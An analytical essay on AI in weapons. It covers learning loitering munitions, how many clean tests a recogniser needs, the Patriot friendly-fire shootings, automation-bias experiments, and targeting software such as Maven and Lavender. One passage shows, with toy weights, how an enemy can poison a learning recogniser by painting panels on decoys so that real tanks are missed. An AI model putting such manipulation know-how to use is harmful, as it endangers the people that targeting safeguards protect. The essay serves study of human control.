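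In federated learning, each machine works out its own change to the weights and sends only that change to a central computer, so no central team has to collect the recordings. The computer averages the changes and sends the result to every machine. If ten munitions send an increase of 0.45 in the boxy-body weight and ninety send no change, the shared weight rises by 0.045. Averaging dilutes a fluke from one munition, but a mistake that many munitions make reaches the whole fleet, including those that never flew near the place where it arose.

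A shared update can introduce a new flaw into a thousand weapons overnight. Copies of a frozen recogniser also share the same flaws, but those flaws were present when testers examined it. If jamming blocks an update to some units, the fleet will be running different versions of the software, and two munitions from the same crate may score the same vehicle differently.

### Munitions A and B

Two imaginary weapons will help compare fixed and learning systems. Both are loitering munitions, explosive drones that circle over an area until they crash into a target. They have the same airframe, left the factory with the same model weights and passed the same tests.

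Munition A has a fixed recogniser, while munition B's changes after every sortie. A computer at the launch site takes the video from the flight, estimates what the munition hit or passed over, applies the update rule, and loads the new weights onto the next B to fly without anyone checking them. B therefore counts as an online learner, even though its weights don't change in mid-air. Either munition can select its own targets or have an operator select them, so learning is the only difference between them.

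### What a clean test proves

Before fielding, testers show the common recogniser 3,000 scenes and count a failure whenever it marks a civilian object as a military target. They count no failures, which puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate but does not prove that the rate is zero.

If the recogniser fails with probability p in each scene, and the scenes are independent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 scenes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, and for a higher failure rate it is lower. If the test produces no failures, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", in which the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

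A failure rate of 0.1% can still be high for a weapon used in a large war. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, according to CSIS. At a 0.1% failure rate per flight, a weapon used on that scale would fail about twice a month. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 scenes are frames from 30 videos, and the recogniser tends to get a whole video right or wrong, the testers have only about 30 trials and a bound of roughly 10%. The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so 3,000 scenes from July are weak evidence of how the recogniser will perform in January.

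The bound on munition A's failure rate remains valid as long as the conditions do not change. Munition B's weights are different after its first sortie, so the 3,000 trials establish a bound only for the version that left the factory, although the new version may well be safer.

Testers can rerun the test after every update, which takes little effort if the scenes are recordings. But if the computer keeps only the updates that pass the same 3,000 scenes, it will gradually favour networks that suit those scenes in particular. Some versions will also pass by luck. Out of a hundred versions that each have a true failure rate of 0.1%, about five would pass a fresh test with no failures. Testers could instead examine the learning process itself, by simulating thousands of campaigns with different sequences of updates and testing the recogniser each one produces. That would give a bound on the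 process, but only if the simulated campaigns resemble the real one, including whatever the enemy does to mislead the weapon. Without an argument that covers future updates in advance, B needs a new one after each update.

### How learning goes wrong

Updating the toy recogniser on the army lorry also raised its score for an ambulance from 0.1 to 0.55, because an ambulance has a boxy body too and the weight for its red cross is still zero. The recogniser now treats ambulances as targets. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve several purposes, and the update rule reduces the error only on the latest examples.

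Mixing old examples with new ones helps. If the recogniser had trained on lorries and ambulances alternately, repeated updates would have pushed the red-cross weight well below zero and separated the two. But Munition B learns from whatever it encounters. If it spends two weeks hunting supply convoys on an otherwise empty road, it gets thousands of pictures of lorries and perhaps none of an ambulance.

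Feedback is another problem, because B's camera is destroyed on impact, when it would be most useful to know what B has hit. Suppose the launch-site computer records every impact as a successful strike on a valid target. If B hits a bus that it mistook for an army lorry, the update is the same as for a real lorry, and the next bus scores higher. Decoys cause similar errors, and CSIS notes that both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. If 20 of B's 100 strikes hit decoys, a fifth of its new labels are wrong. All of these errors count a decoy as a valid target, so collecting more data of this kind would not correct them. B also gets no reliable feedback about the real targets it ignored.

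An enemy can exploit learning even when every label is correct. Suppose engineers improve the feedback so that the computer can tell afterwards whether a tank was real or a dummy. The enemy then puts an orange panel on the roof of each dummy. The recogniser starts again from its original weights, with a weight of zero for the panel and a step size of 0.5, and learns from a dummy, a real tank, another dummy and another real tank, in that order. After these four updates, the weights are 0.85 for a barrel, 0.15 for a boxy body and −0.725 for an orange panel. An ordinary tank scores 1.0 and an ambulance 0.15, so the recogniser would make no mistakes on a test with ordinary vehicles. But a real tank with an orange panel scores only 0.275, and B flies past it, so the enemy can now protect its tanks by painting panels on them.

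Restricting the sources of data is a partial defence. Mushtra-E accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft, which should keep out files that an outsider has tampered with. This restriction would not keep out footage of the dummies with orange panels, because the user's own drones filmed them.

All these numbers come from a recogniser with three or four weights. A real network spreads each skill over a great many weights, so a single picture rarely does this much damage. But nobody can find the fault in a real network by reading through its weights, as one can here.

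### When conditions change and the weights do not

A frozen network avoids these failures, but it can still fail when the world changes. Snow may confuse a drone if its makers did not train it on enough kinds of weather, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. In the same article, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that after Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russia's airfields, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so that they would look less like the images loaded into a drone.

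The bound from the 3,000 tests can therefore stop holding for munition A as well, even if nobody changes its software. If the enemy starts moving troops in plain lorries, A will keep scoring the lorries at 0.1, while B could learn to recognise them after one sortie. Hua argues that a machine able to learn "on the job" copes much better with uncertain surroundings, and hopes such weapons could eventually reduce civilian casualties.

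Retraining between missions can repair many of the same faults and leaves time for a person to test the result, but it delays the repair. Zvook's team needs about a week to collect recordings of a new drone, and in that week its sensors may not recognise the sound. That delay is probably tolerable for a microphone. An army whose drones have stopped recognising enemy vehicles may be less willing to wait, and will be tempted to shorten or skip the tests.

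### AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

Much of the AI on fielded drones takes over late in the attack. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian troops use software that locks on to a target and flies the last few hundred metres by itself. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which is made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law and used by dozens of Ukrainian units. The pilot picked out a moving car, waited for a red flash that signalled a lock, and let go of the control stick. In combat, the onboard computer takes over for the final 500 metres. Its network draws on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

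Russia's Molniya drones use simpler software, which follows a moving object that stands out against its background once the operator has locked on to it. The software doesn't classify the object as a tank or anything else. CSIS writes that all the mass-produced versions have basic AI functions. So one of the most common AI-guided weapons in this war has little target-recognition software to retrain.

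By contrast, ZALA Aero, the maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian loitering munition, appears to have retrained the weapon's networks on larger and better datasets. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that data collected from ZALA's munitions shows their AI getting "better and better". Retraining would explain this, but CSIS reports that the Lancet has also received better sensors, which would improve performance even without retraining.

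The V2U drone reportedly runs a trained copy of YOLOv5, a widely available object-detection network. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, which is the main reason CSIS considers the drone fully autonomous. However, more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet. CSIS's evidence is fairly strong for the later drones, since an operator cannot steer a drone that has no radio link. It is weaker for the attack in May, because drones intercepted in the following weeks still had modems.

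A V2U without a modem cannot receive new weights in flight, but Russian engineers could still load a new network before launch. It also cannot transmit its footage, and the attack version destroys itself. The engineers could still recover footage from the reconnaissance version, which lands by parachute.

There is no public figure for how often either side retrains its drones. In March 2025, CSIS wrote that Ukrainian engineers train small networks on small datasets so that they can update them quickly, and that they "frequently retrain" target recognisers to keep up with decoys and camouflage. It gave no interval. The closest figure is Zvook's week, which covers only data collection.

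The Avengers team's training platform now holds over five million labelled battlefield frames, and Ukraine opened it to British companies in September 2026, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The companies cannot download the frames, and Ukraine delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A network trained there will therefore lag somewhat behind conditions at the front. More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models on another collection of combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

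The published results fall far short of the standard of the 3,000 clean tests. A system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in live video, according to a ministry announcement relayed by shelter.in.ua. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, even though the training data included plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. Hipp puts his company's network at over 80% certainty, but this seems to be the confidence score the network assigns to each vehicle, which can be high even when the identification is wrong. None of these figures measures how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, which is what matters most for the rule of distinction.

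### Does any fielded weapon learn online?

No fielded weapon has been publicly confirmed to learn during use, but a few statements sound as if some do. Hipp says that Lancelot's model is "learning with every mission flown", but he also mentions its "next iteration", which suggests that the company collects footage and releases new versions. CSIS writes that machine learning methods, including reinforcement learning, let a drone system learn from each operation, but adds that the AI on Ukrainian battlefields had so far been limited to basic object recognition and tracking.

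Practical constraints favor training a weapon's software somewhere other than on the weapon. Training takes much more memory and computing power than inference, and The Fourth Law's guidance module, with its camera and small computer, costs about $50 to $100. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that machine learning is easier to put into drones when the task is specific and predictable and needs little processing. A munition that explodes on its first successful attack also has no later flight in which to use what it learned, unless it first sends that information to other weapons. These obstacles are smaller for gun turrets, ground robots and drones that drop a bomb and return, so online learning is more likely to appear in those systems.

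Outsiders might not notice if a weapon started learning after it was fielded, because the manufacturer could turn learning on with an ordinary software update, without changing the hardware. Examining captured weapons might reveal this, for example if two copies of the same software version contained different weights. But Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones to stop Russia from copying it, which would also make this comparison difficult.

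## When does a human supervisor really control a weapon?

People can lose control of a weapon even if its software never changes. An operator in or on the loop has real control only if they could reasonably reach a different answer from the machine's and act on it.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw three conditions from a study of 28 air defence systems. Operators must understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them, and they must be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of simply trusting them. Bode and Watts add that operators should be able to abort an attack. In practice, an operator needs:

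- information that doesn't come from the machine, since someone who sees only a box labelled "tank" can add nothing to the software's judgment;
- time to weigh that information;
- training in how the machine fails, as well as in how to run it;
- authority to refuse, without fear of punishment if the refusal turns out to be a mistake;
- a means of stopping the attack that works before the weapon hits.

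Meeting some of these conditions does not make up for missing the others. For example, an operator with an hour to decide gains little from that time without any information to check.

### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is an American air defence system that dates from the 1980s and shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, largely by how it flies. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sit in a control station and see these classifications as icons on a screen.

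Like the C-RAM gun, the Patriot system has a semi-autonomous mode and a supervised one. In the first, called semi-automatic, it will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in the second, called automatic, it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017) describes these modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist.

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying ballistic missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely, so the Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to take part directly. After the war,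 the Army was convinced that it worked. Official figures credited the Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9 percent, as Bode and Watts recount.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on a nearby Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent out an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

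The British inquiry found several reasons why the crew had so little to set against the symbol:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. A Tornado coming in to land fitted them.
- The aircraft's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used, but it did not have the codes loaded.
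- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters and not that the computer fired by itself.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, so it's hard to call the decision to fire reckless.

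Accounts differ on how far the machine acted alone. Hawley traces both 2003 shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, while the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. Even if a person approved the shot, they had no independent evidence that the symbol was wrong.

The Patriot's software was fixed. The British inquiry describes criteria that people had programmed into the computer, although Bode and Watts write that the system's algorithm "was trained on a data set", which might suggest machine learning. Nothing in the case depends on the software having changed since its last test.

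### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radar interference had created a false track. A Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and this one homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

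The U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different explanation, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others "increasingly confident". Operators who rely on the same kind of radar and the same classification software can all make the same mistake, so their agreement may not be good confirmation.

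In both accounts, the crews responded to a missile that didn't exist. Hawley's account also shows how a safeguard that relies on human approval can fail. Nothing would have fired without the tactical director's deliberate action, but the director either did not know or did not remember what that action would do. In one respect this is worse than pressing a button when a light bulb goes on, because the person pressing that button knows it fires a weapon.

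Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, but in this case they had very little time to do so. White, the Navy pilot, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later, according to his father's account in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a 2004 news story reprinted by NBC News Clone.

### Who answered for the shootings

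Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

In the second case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought a reprimand unwarranted and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to the NBC News Clone reprint. But when Central Command released its summary, more than 20 months after White's death, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

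Investigators faulted the Army's training and the Patriot's design. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the crews' errors to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

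Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper. After the war, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Why trusting the machine seemed reasonable

American Patriot units fired at eleven targets in the invasion, and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Yet the units mistakenly fired on only about one in 20,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign.

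The two figures are compatible because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose a system detects every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had watched thousands of aircraft pass safely would have good reason to trust the system in general, but would still need to doubt each missile alarm.

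Most of the time, the crew have nothing to do. The general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect someone to stay vigilant while monitoring a machine that almost always works. Operators who only monitor notice problems more slowly, take longer to regain control and lose skills they no longer practise. American policy had for years required "positive human control" over such systems but never clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

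### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In the Patriot shootings, this bias is hard to distinguish from a lack of evidence, because the crews had little information besides what the machine gave them. In experiments, researchers can control what people know and observe what they do when the machine's recommendation conflicts with their own judgment.

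*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

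Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and reversed the corresponding decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. Their accuracy in these cases fell to 53.8 percent, barely better than chance. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. A second experiment, which varied how human a virtual robot seemed, also found that most people deferred to it when it disagreed.

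Changing an answer in this situation can be rational. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should defer to an independent adviser who is right more often. The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was such an adviser. They did keep some judgment of their own, because they were more willing to change answers that had been wrong. Their accuracy therefore stayed above about 46 percent, the level it would have dropped to if they had reversed 58.3 percent of their answers at random.

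The task was a memory test under deliberately poor conditions, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model real military targeting. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. This is an important similarity to real operations, where an operator who rarely hears what a strike hit has little chance to learn whether a system's advice is good.

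Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task set in a national security context. They were told that their help came from either a human or an AI, and that this adviser was either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

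This could be a problem for armies, because a short introductory course might move recruits from mild distrust to overtrust. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. Its participants were also members of the public, who had not spent months learning how a particular system fails.

Working with a machine may also affect a person's judgment when the machine is absent. In the third experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with the help of a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. They also applied the bias to ambiguous images. If the same happens to weapon operators, someone who has used targeting software for a year may no longer be an independent check on it, even with a separate camera.

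Newer evidence gives some reason to doubt that overtrust is universal. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. However, the study relied on people's own accounts of their reasoning, and few people would say they follow anything blindly, whereas Holbrook and colleagues measured what participants did. The two studies also asked participants for different kinds of judgement, and people who reject a robot's moral advice may still accept its identification of a vehicle as a tank.

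### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure an operator's responsibility, by which they mean the person's causal share in what the whole system does, not blame. The measure is based on how well someone could predict the final action from the machine's output alone. If that output fully determines the action, the operator's share is zero.

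The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In general, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. For an operator who receives recommendations from a weapon, the formula is:

responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action (engage or abort), and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the classification, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The score runs from 0, when the classification fully determines the action, to 1, when it gives no information about the action.

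Suppose a machine recommends "engage" half the time and "abort" half the time, and the operator reverses 10 percent of each. The final actions are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty about the final action is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits, which gives a score of 0.47. An operator who reverses only 1 percent scores about 0.08.

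These scores do not depend on whether the reversals were sensible. An operator who ignores the screen and reverses one recommendation in ten at random also scores 0.47, and one who decides everything by tossing a coin scores 1, the maximum. The participants in Holbrook's first experiment ended up contradicting the robot about 21 percent of the time, which would give them a score of roughly 0.75 if they treated both kinds of advice alike. By this measure they had a large share in the outcome, although listening to the robot had made their decisions much worse.

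A low score can also mislead. An operator who carefully checks every recommendation and approves them all because they are correct scores 0, and so does one who approves them all without checking. To tell the two apart, testers could insert known errors into exercises, then count how many the operator catches and how many correct recommendations the operator rejects.

The model is more useful for showing what happens as machines improve. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how well the machine distinguishes targets from non-targets and has separate information about each target. In their main example, the operator's score drops below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at making this distinction, because a rational operator will usually defer to it. If the machine is less than a third as good, the score is close to 1.

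Douer and Meyer also find that approving attacks and being able to veto them can produce the same score, since the same information reaches the operator either way. This result does not account for time. A distracted operator who does nothing prevents an attack that needs approval but permits one that goes ahead unless vetoed. They also assume that the behaviour of both operator and machine is stable, which makes the measure easier to apply to a fixed system.

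### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish worries that an operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the system and the organisation behind it. Bode and Watts see this risk in air defence, where operators at the bottom of the chain of command can be blamed for failures in how others designed and ran the system.

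The Patriot shootings fit this description only in part. The Army board singled out the tactical director, but Central Command took no action against anyone. The friends and families of the dead saw inquiries list a dozen causes and hold no individual answerable for any of them, rather than an operator unfairly punished.

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy F/A-18s for enemy missiles and fired at both, hitting one. According to Task & Purpose, the Navy's investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the incident. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems broke down eleven times a day on average, and that the ship had spent only seven of the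 previous 45 days with its carrier group. The captain could have declined to fire, so some of the blame seems fair, but other people were responsible for sending the ship into combat with unreliable equipment and little practice alongside the aircraft it was protecting.

One reply to Elish is that better training and interfaces can give operators the control they lack. This is partly convincing, because many of the failures of 2003 had ordinary remedies. Someone could have loaded the missing codes, installed a cockpit warning for the Tornado's fault, or told crews which kinds of target the computer confused. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army changed its training, and instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications.

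Even so, Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and the Army still moved people out of the job before they mastered it. Simulators help, but the rare situations in which an operator most needs to step in are difficult to rehearse. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for this kind of work. Schwarz is even more pessimistic, arguing in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that the speed and complexity of AI-enabled weapons undermine the capacities a person needs for moral judgment, however good the interface.

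The reply is most convincing when operators have time to use their training and the interface. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This added human judgment, but Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often impractical against ballistic missiles because they arrive too soon. He accepts that a mass missile attack may require a high level of automation.

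In such cases, people have to exercise most of their control before the missile appears. Commanders can decide when to switch on automatic mode, how broad the classification criteria should be, and where friendly aircraft may fly. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would have protected the Tornado without requiring the crew to do anything more in the one minute they had. The people who make these decisions have days or weeks to gather information and can refuse to deploy a system that isn't ready. It makes more sense to hold them responsible for a foreseeable error than to blame an operator who has ten seconds to notice it.

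## Does approving a target proposed by software count as control?

Like the operator of a weapon, a person who approves targets proposed by software has control only if they can discover that a proposal is wrong and reject it. Most definitions of lethal autonomous weapons exclude such software because a person decides on each strike. The weapon used may be an ordinary missile that flies to the coordinates it was given. Bondar and Mande's proposal at CSIS would treat targeting software as a weapon, but the Pentagon has not adopted it.

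### From sensor data to a strike

The American military's main targeting program is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan describes Maven as the centre of a set of AI systems that combined hundreds of intelligence sources to recommend targets. An attack planned this way has roughly five steps:

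1. Satellites, drones and other sensors collect images and signals, and intelligence agencies supply records of known sites and people.
2. The software recognises objects in the images and links them to the records.
3. It ranks possible targets and suggests a weapon for each.
4. People check the proposals.
5. A commander approves the strike, and a crew carries it out.

People make important choices before the check in step 4, which is the obvious place for human judgment. Analysts write the records, engineers decide what the software should treat as a sign of military use, and someone decides how long the list should be.

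Lengthening the list makes the check harder. Suppose a program ranks 10,000 buildings, and four of its top 200 are civilian. A commander who wants more targets asks for the top 1,000, which includes buildings the program rated less likely to be military, and 100 of the 1,000 are civilian. The reviewers now have five times as many proposals to check and 25 times as many mistakes to catch.

People can be better than the software at identifying objects. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These numbers are old, and Maven has probably improved. But an analyst that much more accurate than the program had good reason to overrule it, provided they had time to study the image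 for themselves.

### Lavender

In April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli program that proposed people as targets. According to his +972 Magazine article, *‘Lavender’*, the program was designed to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. Sources told the magazine that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

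According to a passage that Longreads (2024) quotes from the article, officers did not have to examine why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. One source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. They did this even though they knew the program made errors in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

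One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked. The army did not necessarily attack all of them, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on the list are wrongly marked, and one of those 10 is a woman. The officer removes her and approves the other 99, nine of whom are wrongly marked. The check reduces the error rate from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

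Even if the army has identified the right man, it must also decide whether it may bomb his home. The rule of proportionality requires someone to estimate who else is in the building and weigh their lives against the military value of killing him. Other officers may have done this separately, but 20 seconds is hardly enough time for it.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. But Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

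Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree mainly about what that person did. The evidence that the check was cursory comes from six intelligence officials, who were well placed to know but whom outsiders cannot question. The military could answer them by publishing its records of how long reviews took, what officers looked at and how many proposals they rejected. If the program was wrong about a tenth of the time and officers rejected only one proposal in a hundred, they were missing most of its mistakes.

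### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

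The school was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Just Security reports that satellite images show it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. American forces fired on coordinates from the agency's database, according to preliminary findings described in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

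There were several chances to correct the record. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main target database. Before the war, senior officers were warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", three sources told CNN. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

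Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, also identified over-reliance on AI as a cause. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

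Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays more of Bloomberg's findings. The Pentagon had cut roughly 90 percent of its staff working to reduce civilian harm, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Some of the command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

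Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven may well have worked as designed, and former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely performed their tasks as programmed. But if the staff thought the program was checking the age of the intelligence, and the company thought this was the military's job, the program could still have made the strike more likely, because the staff would have had less reason to look for a newer photograph.

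Sources for an earlier Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed the strike to human error. According to the article, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. The two accounts are compatible, since people left a false record in the database, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved it.

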